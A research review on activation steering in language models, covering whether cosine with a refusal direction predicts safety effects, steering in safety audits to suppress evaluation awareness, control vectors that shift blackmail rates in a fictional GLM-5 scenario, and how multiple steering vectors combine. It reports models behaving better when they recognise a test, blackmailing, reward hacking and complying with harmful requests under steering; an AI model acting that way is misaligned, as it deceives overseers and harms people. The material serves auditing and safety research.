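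One safeguard that takes little compute would be to calculate the cosine between a new steering vector and the model's refusal direction, and to approve the vector if the cosine is near zero. Studies disagree on whether this check works. In five of the six models that Li and colleagues tested, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variance in how much different vectors changed the rate of unsafe responses. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship in their three models. The check would need a clearly positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal, but they found correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, with 95% confidence intervals that reached no higher than 0.19.

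The two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues obtained their figure from adversarial prompts, where refusal is always relevant, and their statistics imply that they used only about nine vectors per model. Ong and colleagues used around 50 vectors per model but averaged over all six contexts, only one of which consists of borderline-harmful requests. The cosine may therefore be informative only in some settings. A developer with a new vector can't tell whether their setting is one of these, so a low cosine isn't evidence that the vector is safe.

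Another result from Li and colleagues counts against relying on the cosine. They subtracted from each steering vector the part that lies along the refusal direction. In the models above 3 billion parameters, this shrank the change in unsafe responses by only about 15% to 25%, though most of the change should have disappeared if that part had caused it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part. Even purely linear layers could recreate it, since a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction at one layer may not be perpendicular to it after multiplication by W.

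The propagation forecast isn't yet accurate enough for developers to skip testing refusal on the steered model. For four core safety behaviours, its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.18 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 7B.

### Steering in laboratory audits

Side effects also complicate safety audits in which auditors steer the model. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and this evaluation awareness is increasingly common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that it shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, by Anthropic's own scoring. cheema objects that the model's system card (its published safety report) gives almost no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes behaviour. Auditors can estimate this by suppressing evaluation awareness with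 a steering vector and checking whether the model misbehaves more.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes Anthropic's 2025 steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One vector stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't change its rate of misaligned behaviour, while another raised that rate to 8%. The second vector may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or it may have caused the misbehaviour as a side effect.

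To separate these explanations, auditors can compare the vector with a control vector that should be unrelated to the behaviour. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith) describes such a comparison. Following the method from Anthropic's February 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a team at the UK's AI Security Institute steered the open-weight model GLM-5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail someone. One control vector, made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail. Steering towards "top shelf" led to none, and the model often remarked that it was in a test. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detected real evaluation gaming, but it advises caution about safety claims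 based on steering.

The cross-effect matrix makes this less surprising. If a third to a half of all behaviour pairs are coupled, a vector from an unrelated contrast isn't a neutral control. Random directions may be safer. In the study by Ong and colleagues, they changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but the study tested them on just six entries of the matrix.

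A random direction had a much larger effect in an experiment on Qwen3.6 27B. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector for the difference between "a script will grade your answer" and "a person will grade your answer". A commenter rebuilt this vector and compared it with a random one of the same length. As the strength went from −0.3 to 0.3, the grading vector raised the rate of leaking in a simulated scenario from 34% to 92%. The random vector lowered it from 94% to 48%, a change nearly as large. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the grading vector lowered accuracy from 88% to 80%, while the random vector changed it by less than half a percentage point. A random control that has little effect on one measure can therefore have a large effect on another.

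Auditors therefore need more than one control vector. They could build many vectors of equal length from unrelated contrasts and measure how widely their effects vary on each test. The effect of an evaluation-awareness vector would count as specific only if it fell outside that range.

The side effects of one steering vector can come from different parts of it. The two grading prompts differed in who grades and in whether the grader rewards a correct answer or a good one overall. The commenter used all four combinations of these factors to separate the part of the vector specific to each, then steered with each part. The part for who grades reproduced most of the original vector's effect on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The part for what the grader rewards had little effect on reward hacking, but it affected lethal actions in a simulated scenario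 more than the other part did.

Another way to check steering results is to compare them with unsteered transcripts, as Anthropic did in its April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or a cautious, perfectionist persona had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, the activations just before destructive actions also showed more positive emotion than usual, and less negative emotion and rigour. The steering results are therefore less likely to be an artefact of unnatural activations. The emotions themselves still may not be the cause, because their vectors may share a component that affects how long the model deliberates.

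## What happens when several steering vectors are added

Developers often want several changes at once, such as a model that is more honest, more concise and less flattering. If steering effects add, a developer can test each vector alone and then combine them freely. Otherwise, every combination needs its own test, and twenty vectors form 190 pairs before counting larger combinations.

### One summed vector or several layers

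An early attempt to combine steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat went badly. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) built contrastive vectors for five behaviours: myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), wealth-seeking, sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They measured how often the model chose the answer matching each behaviour in two-option questions.

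They first combined the five vectors into one in eight ways, taking the sum or the mean, using equal or tuned weights, and adding or subtracting the result at one layer. Only myopia still moved substantially in the intended direction. No combined vector had much effect on wealth-seeking, and the effect on immigration was generally the opposite of what was intended.

They then added each vector at a different layer, from layer 11 for myopia to layer 15 for immigration. Myopia and wealth-seeking changed about as much as when each was steered alone. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were weaker and less stable, and the sycophancy vector had barely worked even by itself. Accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points at a coefficient of 1.

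The strengths in the two experiments didn't match, which weakens the apparent evidence for spreading vectors over layers. Van der Weij and colleagues tried the separate vectors at 81 strengths and each combined vector at only one. Averaging five vectors also cuts each to a fifth of its strength. When the researchers subtracted the vectors with tuned weights, sycophancy had a weight of 5 and the others had weights of 0.5 to 2, so the sycophancy vector may have dominated the sum even though it barely affected sycophancy.

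Two years later, separate layers gave better results in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) scaled every vector to length 1 and tuned a layer and a strength for each. One vector changed the output language, one made the model comply with harmful requests, and one made it concise. They scored each combination on how well it achieved all its targets while staying relevant, and compared it with a prompt asking for the same things. The language and compliance vectors together scored higher than the prompt in all four models on average, while the language and conciseness vectors together generally scored lower.

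Kang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from overlap between the vectors. All the cosines were close to zero, but those between the language and conciseness vectors were slightly positive in later layers. The use of prompting as the baseline could explain the difference just as well. Models often refused the harmful requests despite the prompt, so the compliance vector could easily do better, whereas models readily follow a prompt to be brief. Outperforming a prompt shows that a combination is useful, but it doesn't show that the vectors' effects add.

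### Pairs with all four conditions

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence for additive steering. They built ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and used them to steer models such as Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the responses expressed each trait on a scale from 0 to 100.

Their first argument is that the response to a single vector is close to linear. Between coefficients of −1 and 2, most personality scores from an adapted questionnaire had a correlation above 0.9 with the coefficient. This is a weak test because it uses only a few coefficients. For example, the vector for carelessness gave scores of 0.7, 2.8, 83.8 and 96.2 on the judge's 0–100 scale at coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2. The correlation is 0.93, even though most of the rise happens between 0 and 1.

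Their test of a pair of vectors is much better evidence, because it includes all four conditions needed to calculate an interaction. They added the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous", each with a coefficient of 1. Inventiveness scored 87.9 with both vectors and 88.4 with its own vector alone, while nervousness scored 44.8 with both and 45.6 with its own alone. They also measured carelessness, which neither vector targets. It scored 2.8 without either vector, and the two vectors raised it by 0.7 and 7.7 when added separately. Adding both increases to the starting score gives 11.2, which matches the score measured with both vectors.

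The nervous vector probably raises carelessness because the two traits' vectors overlap, with a cosine of 0.60. So the experiment also illustrates that vectors can overlap and still have additive effects. But it tests only one pair at one moderate strength, and the scores have no error bars. In another of the paper's experiments, single scores had 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.2 points. If the same holds here, the interactions, which each combine four scores, are uncertain by about ±2.4 points.

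That other experiment contains a large interaction. Feng and colleagues held the "outgoing" vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. With the outgoing vector present, subtracting the compassionate vector lowered compassion from 91.0 to 85.3, a drop of 5.7 points. Without the outgoing vector, the same subtraction lowered compassion from 90.8 to 71.8, a drop of 19.0 points, according to scores reported elsewhere in the paper. Extraversion hardly changed when the compassionate vector was varied, and Feng and colleagues took this as proof that the two vectors are causally independent, but it shows only that the compassionate vector has little side effect on extraversion.

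The ceiling of the scale doesn't explain the gap, because the drops are still far apart (1.35 and 0.56) when we treat the scores as percentages and convert them to log-odds. A developer who wanted an outgoing but less compassionate model would get less than a third of the expected reduction in compassion.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report a similar grid for sycophancy and warmth in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They wanted a model for psychotherapy that is warm without being sycophantic. When they subtracted a sycophancy vector and added a warmth vector, warmth fell from 61.5% to 30.0%, which they attribute to interference between the vectors. The table shows how the interaction is calculated for both studies. A minus sign marks a subtracted vector.

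| Vectors | Trait measured | Neither | First only | Second only | Sum predicts | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive, nervous | Inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | 63.1 | 88.2 | 87.9 | −0.3 |
| Inventive, nervous | Nervous | 13.0 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 44.8 | −0.6 |
| Inventive, nervous | Careless | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Outgoing, −compassionate | Compassionate | 90.8 | 91.0 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 85.3 | +13.3 |
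| −Sycophancy, warmth | Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 31.0 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| −Sycophancy, warmth | Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 45.5 | 51.5 | +6.0 |

The low warmth score is almost exactly what addition predicts. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowers warmth by 35 points, and adding the warmth vector raises it by only 4.5. The low score is therefore a side effect of subtracting the sycophancy vector, and it would occur even in a perfectly additive model. The 6-point interaction on sycophancy could be real or noise. The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per condition. With 200 independent answers per condition, the standard error of the interaction would be about 6 points, though using the same questions in every condition may reduce it.

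### All pairs of 19 traits

The broadest evidence on how common interactions are comes from *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), which tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. The traits included evil, sarcasm, humour, optimism and the Big Five. For each pair, the researchers added both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5, and another language model scored each trait from 0 to 100.

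They compared each trait's score in the pair with its maximum score under single-vector steering, and sorted the pairs by three rules:

- *Constructive*: both traits score at least 50, and neither loses more than 20 points.
- *Dominant*: one trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20 points.
- *Destructive*: both traits lose more than 20 points.

Of the 171 pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive. The vectors therefore did not combine at full strength in at least 107 pairs.

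The rules overlap and leave gaps. If two traits each score 95 alone and 70 together, the pair is destructive because both lose 25 points, but it is also dominant because both still score above 50. If two traits score 55 and 90 alone and 45 and 85 together, the pair fits none of the rules. Since every pair received exactly one label, Zeng and colleagues must have decided such cases some other way. The exact counts are therefore less informative than the overall pattern.

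More importantly, the labels don't measure interactions, because they leave out what each vector does to the other trait on its own. In the sycophancy and warmth example, warmth scored 66.0 with its own vector and 30.0 with both. The rules count that as a loss of 36 points, although the interaction was only −1. Some of the 107 pairs may also have lost points because the vectors' separate effects added up. The rules also compare each pair with the trait's best single score. If that score came from a different layer or a lower coefficient than the pair used, part of the apparent loss comes from that difference and not from the second vector.

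The most striking result concerns traits that the model shows by default. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 and steering adds at most 10 points. They call it steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. Three of the 19 traits were natural and the other 16 steerable:

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
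| Natural and natural | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural and steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Steerable and steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Every destructive pair joins two traits that the model doesn't show by default. Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors that stabilise the combination. But because natural traits have high baselines, the same pattern would appear if adding a second vector weakened all steering effects equally. Suppose it wiped out the effects of both vectors. A natural trait would stay near its baseline of 70 or more, because it doesn't depend on its vector, while a steerable trait that starts at 10 would fall back to 10. Two natural traits would then form a constructive pair, a natural and a steerable trait a dominant one, and two steerable traits a destructive one.

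The study also didn't control the total length of the added vectors. It kept each vector at its original length and applied a coefficient of 2.5. When two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is then as long as a single vector with a coefficient of 3.5, but the single-vector tests stopped at 2.5. Destructive pairs had an average cosine of 0.24, which raises the equivalent coefficient to 3.9. Some pairs may have collapsed only because the combined vector was too long. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test random vectors of matching length, which would have shown whether the content of the second vector matters.

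Sampling noise is a smaller concern. In the single-vector steering runs with individual scores, the standard deviation at a coefficient of 2.5 averaged 17 points. With about 200 responses, that gives a standard error of just over 1 point. Similar noise in the pairs could move some of them across the 20-point line, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce 40 destructive pairs.

### Up to four writing styles

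In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering vectors on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for 36 writing preferences from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing. These preferences, such as using emojis or rhymes, are easier for a reader to check than vague personality traits. For each vector, they chose the layer and coefficient that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping the average coherence score at or above 75 out of 100.

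Even when used alone, the vectors varied greatly in how well they produced their styles. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest styles to produce in both models, while rhymes, screenplays and conditional sentences were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that models often use anyway and that affect the whole text. Rhyme, for example, matters mainly at the end of a line, but a steering vector is applied at every token.

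They then compared four ways of combining two vectors:

1. *Orthogonalised.* They remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, multiply both by their tuned coefficients and add them.
2. *Different layers.* They add each vector at a separate layer with its tuned coefficient.
3. *Tuned mean.* They multiply the vectors by their tuned coefficients and take the average.
4. *Unit norm.* They scale every vector to length 1, take the average and multiply it by a common strength.

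The first and third methods differ from the second only when both vectors have the same best layer. The table shows how many points of trait expression each method lost relative to single vectors, and how coherent the text was. The standard errors of the losses were 2.4 to 3.5 points.

| Method | Dose of each vector | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: coherence | Llama: points lost | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
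| Orthogonalised | Full, minus any overlap | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | Full | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | Half, or full if the best layers differ | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | About one average vector length | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | About one average vector length | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Adding a second vector thus lowered scores by 16 to 40 points. The methods that kept the vectors at full strength mostly produced incoherent text, and those that kept the text coherent still lost at least 20 points. Adding the vectors at different layers didn't help, although the 2024 experiment had suggested it would. As the results of Shih and colleagues suggested, the first vector is still in the residual stream when the second is added.

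For three and four vectors, Subbiah and colleagues switched to PLUME's own tasks, which are writing summaries and emails. Another judge scored how well each text matched a preference, from −2 to 2. Scores fell with each added vector, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or less. A score below zero presumably means that the text lacks the requested style, not that the vectors had the opposite effect.

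These results also include a loss from changing the task. The vectors came from answers to short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?", and their effects often changed on summaries and emails. Second-person narration and header structure transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. More styles weakened in summaries than in emails, perhaps because a summary leaves less room for personality. The judge also changed with the task, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. A weak result with four vectors on these tasks therefore can't be attributed to the number of vectors alone.

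### Dilution and interaction

Averaging steering vectors reduces the strength of each one. The average of two vectors contains half of each, and the average of four contains a quarter of each. This dilution alone makes the model express each concept less strongly, even if the vectors don't affect each other.

Dilution alone can produce losses as large as those in the table. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, halving the coefficient of the nervous vector from 2 to 1 lowered its trait score from 96.8 to 45.6, a loss of 51 points with no second vector added. For the inventive vector, the same change lowered the score by only 8 points. The loss depends on where the two coefficients lie on the vector's response curve.

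To separate dilution from interaction, one needs to test each vector alone at its reduced dose. Here is an invented example for trait A:

| Vectors added | Score for trait A |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| A at full dose | 80 |
| A at half dose | 45 |
| B at half dose | 15 |
| A and B at half dose | 40 |

Comparing the pair with A alone at full dose would show a 40-point drop in the trait, from 80 to 40. Halving A's dose accounts for 35 of those points. The other 5 are a side effect of B, which alone lowers the trait from 20 to 15. The interaction is the pair's score minus the scores for A at half dose and B alone, plus the unsteered score. This gives 40 − 45 − 15 + 20 = 0, so the effects of the two vectors add exactly.

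The unit-norm method dilutes each vector more as the number of vectors grows. Subbiah and colleagues set the common strength to twice the average length of a steering vector at that layer. With two vectors, each contributes one average length, which for a typical vector means a coefficient of about 1. The search used to tune coefficients for single vectors went up to about 5. With four vectors, each contributes only half an average length. If the vectors are perpendicular, the total addition also shrinks, from 1.4 average lengths to 1. This explains why coherence rose as the researchers added more vectors. They suspect the common strength needs to grow with the number of vectors.

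The methods that keep each vector at full strength lost 16 to 29 points, with average coherence between 37 and 56. Dilution can't explain these losses. The likely cause is that the combined vectors were too strong. The researchers had already tuned each vector for the strongest expression that left the text coherent, so many vectors were probably near the limit. Adding two of them pushes the activation past that limit, and garbled text shows neither style well. This is an interaction, but adding a random vector of the same length might have caused it too. If so, the interaction is weak evidence about how the two styles relate.

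### Why the studies disagree

Differences in steering strength may explain much of the disagreement. Feng et al. and Zeng et al. made their vectors with nearly the same procedure and both steered at layer 20, but the additive pair had coefficients of 1 and the 171 pairs had coefficients of 2.5. The cross term αβ·uᵀHv is 6.25 times as large with the larger coefficients. If nothing else changed, an interaction of 2 points, which would be hard to notice in the first experiment, would grow to 12.5 points. The models and most of the traits also differ, so this shows only that the two results are compatible.

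The lengths of the vectors matter in the same way as the coefficients. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that trait vectors vary substantially in length, so the longest can dominate a sum. It also reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for two tones, concise and expert. If the expert vector were twice as long as the concise one, adding both would reduce the push along the concise direction from 1 to 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1. Adding vectors with equal coefficients can therefore nearly cancel one of them before any later layer acts. This cancellation is also a result of overlap, and a developer can calculate it in advance.

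Overlap can also make interactions larger when the response is curved. If u and v point in almost the same direction, uᵀHv is nearly the same as uᵀHu, the curvature of the response to u alone. Adding v is then like adding more of u, so if the response to u tends to flatten or reverse, that appears as an interaction between u and v.

Ogasawara and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of two answers, which avoids the distortion from converting logits to probabilities. They rescaled each vector so that −1 and 1 marked the ends of the range in which it worked well alone. If the effects add, moving one vector across this range should change the score by the same amount whatever the coefficient of the other vector. The vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems had a cosine similarity of 0.87. Moving the power vector across its range changed the power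 score by 0.77 when the coordination vector was at −1 and by 2.28 when it was at 1.

The myopia and wealth-seeking vectors had a cosine of only 0.03, but their effects still didn't quite add. The myopia score varied by 2.02 with the wealth vector at −1 and by 1.61 with it at 1. The wealth score varied by 1.93 with the myopia vector at −1 and by 1.20 with it at 1. So choosing nearly perpendicular vectors seems to reduce interactions without removing them. In the study of 171 pairs, the average cosine was 0.24 for destructive pairs, 0.13 for constructive ones and −0.02 for dominant ones, so a low cosine didn't guarantee a clean combination there either.

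The scoring scales also distort the results. At a coefficient of 2, six of the ten personality vectors had scores above 95 for their own traits, on a scale that ends at 100. If two vectors each raise a trait from 50 to 90, adding their effects gives an expected joint score of 130, so the measured score must fall at least 30 points short. This makes steering look less additive than it is. The ceiling can also hide interactions between vectors. Reducing the careless vector's coefficient from 2 to 1 lowered the score only from 96 to 84, so a second vector could cancel half of the careless vector without changing the score much.

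Finally, some traits can't easily appear in the same text. Zeng and colleagues deliberately included pairs that were likely to clash, such as somber and humorous, whereas the PLUME benchmark groups preferences that are meant to fit together. If a response can't be both somber and funny, no steering method will score high on both. Prompts like those Kang and colleagues used could help identify such conflicts. If the model also scores poorly when a prompt asks for both traits, the problem is probably the traits rather than the vectors.

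### A test that would settle it

A decisive test needs to keep the dose of each trait vector the same whether it appears alone or in a pair, and the total length of the addition the same in every condition. At first these demands seem to conflict, because two vectors together are usually longer than one. Random vectors can fill the gap:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | Two random vectors | B and a random vector |
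| **With A** | A and a random vector | A and B |

Each trait vector now keeps its full strength wherever it appears. Random vectors are almost perpendicular to everything else, so the first three totals match in length if each random vector is as long as the vector it replaces. If A and B are not nearly perpendicular, their sum has a different length. The experimenter can then rescale the random vectors until all four totals match, unless A and B oppose each other so strongly that their sum is shorter than one of them. A single random direction can have a large effect, as in the experiment on Qwen3.6 27B, so each condition with random vectors should average over many of them.

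The experimenter should also run the ordinary grid, with no random vectors, because it shows what a developer would get in practice. If an interaction appears in the ordinary grid but disappears in the grid with random vectors, it comes from the total size of the push, and if it remains, it depends on the particular pair of traits.

Running both grids at full and half strength would test whether curvature explains the interaction. If the interaction comes from the cross term, halving both coefficients should reduce it to about a quarter. If it arises because the activation crosses the edge of a plateau, it could vanish at half strength or remain nearly as large. The strengths should be low enough that neither the measured scores nor the additive prediction comes near the ends of the scale. Besides the judge's scores, the experimenter should record coherence and, where the task has fixed answers,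 the difference between the answers' logits.

A study should report the interaction for each pair and trait, with a confidence interval. If single responses have a standard deviation of 17 points and each condition has n independent responses, the standard error of the interaction is 2 × 17/√n. With 200 responses per condition, the 95% interval is about ±4.7 points, and narrowing it to ±2 takes about 1,100 per condition. Using the same prompts in all four conditions and calculating the interaction for each prompt can reduce the noise, and would also reveal interactions that help on some prompts and hurt on others. With 171 pairs and one trait measured per pair, about nine interactions would appear significant at the 5% level by chance, so the analysis has to correct for multiple comparisons.

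The pairs should include traits with high and low baselines, and vectors with a range of cosine similarities. Otherwise, a study could get almost any result depending on the traits tested.

Experiments could also test a joint vector, built directly from examples that show both traits. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built joint vectors for twelve pairs of personality traits and approximated each as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the two single-trait vectors. On average, the residual, the part this sum could not reproduce, was 0.38 times as long as the joint vector in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 in Qwen3 8B and 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B. A residual of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the joint vector's squared length. Sums of vectors for unrelated traits left residuals about twice as long.

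Each vector came from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring fictional characters, and the joint and single vectors could use different characters, so some of the residual is probably noise. Zai and colleagues didn't test whether the best sum steers the model as well as the joint vector. If the joint vector worked better at the same length, developers would have a reason to build vectors for important combinations directly, even where the effects of the separate vectors add.

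## Alternatives to adding fixed vectors

Steering vectors can overlap, change each other's effects in later layers, and work better on some tokens or prompts than on others. Researchers have therefore developed more flexible methods than adding a fixed sum of vectors. Some of these methods are closer to addition than they appear, and one of the best recent results comes from adding better vectors.

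### Overlap and unequal lengths

*ORBIT* reports a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for casual and empathetic tones in Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.45 between those for concise and expert. The longest vector for a personality trait was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, but only 1.4 times as long at layer 14.

A developer can correct both problems and still add vectors. Scaling every vector to length 1 stops the longest from dominating. If two such vectors have a cosine of −0.45, adding both with a coefficient of 1 moves the activation by only 0.55 along each, and raising both coefficients to 1.82 restores the full movement. However, the combined vector then has a length of 1.91, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors, so later normalisation weakens the rest of the activation more.

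Rotating the activation avoids this cost. Angular steering, which Vu and Nguyen introduced in 2025, uses a plane that contains the attribute's difference-of-means direction b₁ and a second, perpendicular direction b₂. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in this plane, the method computes

h' = (h − p) + |p|·(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂)

At θ = 0°, the part of the activation in the plane points along the attribute direction, and at θ = 90° it is perpendicular to that direction. The activation's length is the same at every angle.

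Rotations for several attributes interfere with each other if a developer applies them one after another. On a scale from 0 to 10, an unsteered model scored 6.75 for empathy and 1.94 for sycophancy. Rotating for empathy and then for sycophancy left empathy at 6.75, while the reverse order raised it to 7.31. Neither order noticeably changed the sycophancy score.

*ORBIT* therefore uses one rotation for all attributes:

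1. Merge the attributes' planes into one subspace.
2. For each attribute k, compute a gate gₖ = max(0, −h·bₖ), where bₖ is the attribute's direction. The gate measures how far the activation points against the attribute.
3. Add up the directions bₖ, weighted by their gates, and scale the sum to length 1.
4. Take the part of the activation that lies in the subspace and turn it to point along this sum, keeping its length.

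In a simplified example, the first two coordinates represent two attributes and the third represents everything else. The activation (−2, −1, 5) has gates of 2 and 1, so the rotation turns it into (2, 1, 5). But (−0.2, −0.1, 5) changes only slightly, to (0.2, 0.1, 5), because rotation has little effect when an activation contains little of the attributes.

For such cases, the method has an optional "boost" that adds the attributes' vectors after the rotation, again weighted by the gates. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average score over pairs of traits was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost, so more than three quarters of the improvement came from adding vectors. With the boost, the activation no longer keeps its exact length.

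Rotation also doesn't make opposed directions compatible. With equal gates, the target direction for the casual and empathetic pair has a cosine of 0.85 with each of the two vectors, but the target for the concise and expert pair has a cosine of only 0.52 with each. The joint rotation hardly helped this opposed pair, which had an average score of 6.63 without steering, 6.91 with the average of separate rotations, and 7.03 with the joint rotation.

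The method still scored higher than contrastive activation addition in 16 of 18 comparisons, which covered three models, two benchmarks and one to three attributes at a time. The exceptions were combinations of three tones in the two larger models. The gains were greatest for personality traits such as deception and evil. With three traits in Llama 3.2 3B, the average score was 1.92 without steering, 2.33 with added vectors and 3.75 with the joint rotation. But the method also scored much higher with only one trait (3.99 against 2.69), so its advantage doesn't come only from combining attributes better.

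These scores are hard to compare when the number of target attributes differs. The unsteered model's average score on tones was 3.80 with one target and 5.22 with three, although every tone occurs equally often in both sets. The judge apparently gives different scores when it rates several tones at once.

### Vectors that meet a changed activation

Researchers usually extract steering vectors from an unsteered model. But if one vector is added at layer 10 and another at layer 15, the second is added to activations that the first has already changed. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the vectors in sequence. The steering vector for each Big Five trait is the weights of a logistic regression. The first regression is trained on unsteered activations, and each later one is trained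 on a mixture of unsteered activations and activations steered with the earlier vectors at random strengths.

The method can reduce overlap because the earlier vectors' random strengths are unrelated to the new trait's labels, so the regression gives little weight to the directions in which those vectors shift the activation. Hoppe and colleagues found much lower cosines between sequentially trained vectors. The mixture may also average out some interactions, as mixed training does for truth probes, but the cosines don't measure that.

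The main test used one personality profile in Llama 3 8B: more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5, and perplexity measured how unnatural the text had become:

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
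| In sequence, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential training moved every trait further and did less damage to the text. But it had almost no useful effect at random layers, so the choice of layers mattered as much as the training. The method still adds fixed vectors, so its better results suggest that some failures of addition come from poorly chosen vectors.

### Vectors that suit only some tokens

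Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?" as an example. A vector against bias is relevant at "harmed" but not at "the". Their method, MAT-STEER, gives each attribute t a gate that decides how much of its vector θₜ to add at each token:

h' = h + Σ σ(wₜ·h + bₜ)·θₜ

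The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.9 at "harmed" and 0.05 at "the", the method adds 18 times as much of the vector at "harmed" as at "the". It then rescales the activation to its original length.

Training adjusts the vectors and gates so that activations from undesirable answers become more like those from desirable ones. It also penalises open gates and overlap between the vectors.

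Every gate takes the same unsteered activation as input, so before the rescaling, the change from two attributes is exactly the sum of their separate changes. Gating lets a vector's strength vary from token to token, but it still assumes that attributes add.

On Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-STEER scored 61.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 49.9% for the unsteered model and 52.7% for inference-time intervention, an older method with fixed vectors. It also did best on tests of toxicity and bias. Nguyen and colleagues then added penalties separately to a basic version that scored 53.8% on TruthfulQA. The penalty on overlap raised the score by 0.6 points and the penalty on open gates raised it by 2.9, so choosing where to steer seems to have mattered more than removing overlap.

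These three tests measure one attribute each. On HelpSteer, which rates responses on five attributes, MAT-STEER had the higher average score in 71.6% of comparisons with inference-time intervention. It did much worse when *ORBIT* retested it. With three personality traits in Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average score only from 1.71 to 1.78. On HelpSteer prompts, it lowered the helpfulness of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 3.47 to 3.23 on a scale from 0 to 4. That model already scored near the top of the scale, so it had little room to improve. Still, the original gains may not carry over to other models and traits.

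### Directions that change with the context

K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Linear Steering*, derives the direction from a classifier. They train a small neural network to recognise the attributes from the activation, then move the activation in the direction that raises the target attributes' scores:

h' = h + α·∇(average score of the target attributes)

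For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every activation, so the method reduces to adding a fixed vector. For a neural network, the gradient depends on the activation.

K-Steering adapts each attribute's direction to the activation, but when it takes a single step, as in the main experiments, it combines attributes by averaging. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so targeting attributes A and B produces half of A's change plus half of B's. Only further steps can produce an interaction between the attributes, because the gradients are different at the new position.

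Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on one to three tones or debating styles in models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. It beat averaged contrastive vectors in every setting, but the scores came from another neural classifier with the same design, applied to the final layer. Steering along one classifier's gradient could raise another's score without changing the text much. When a language model was used to judge the text for the 15 combinations with the largest differences, its verdict matched the classifier's on 10. Coin tosses would match on 10 or more about 15% of the time.

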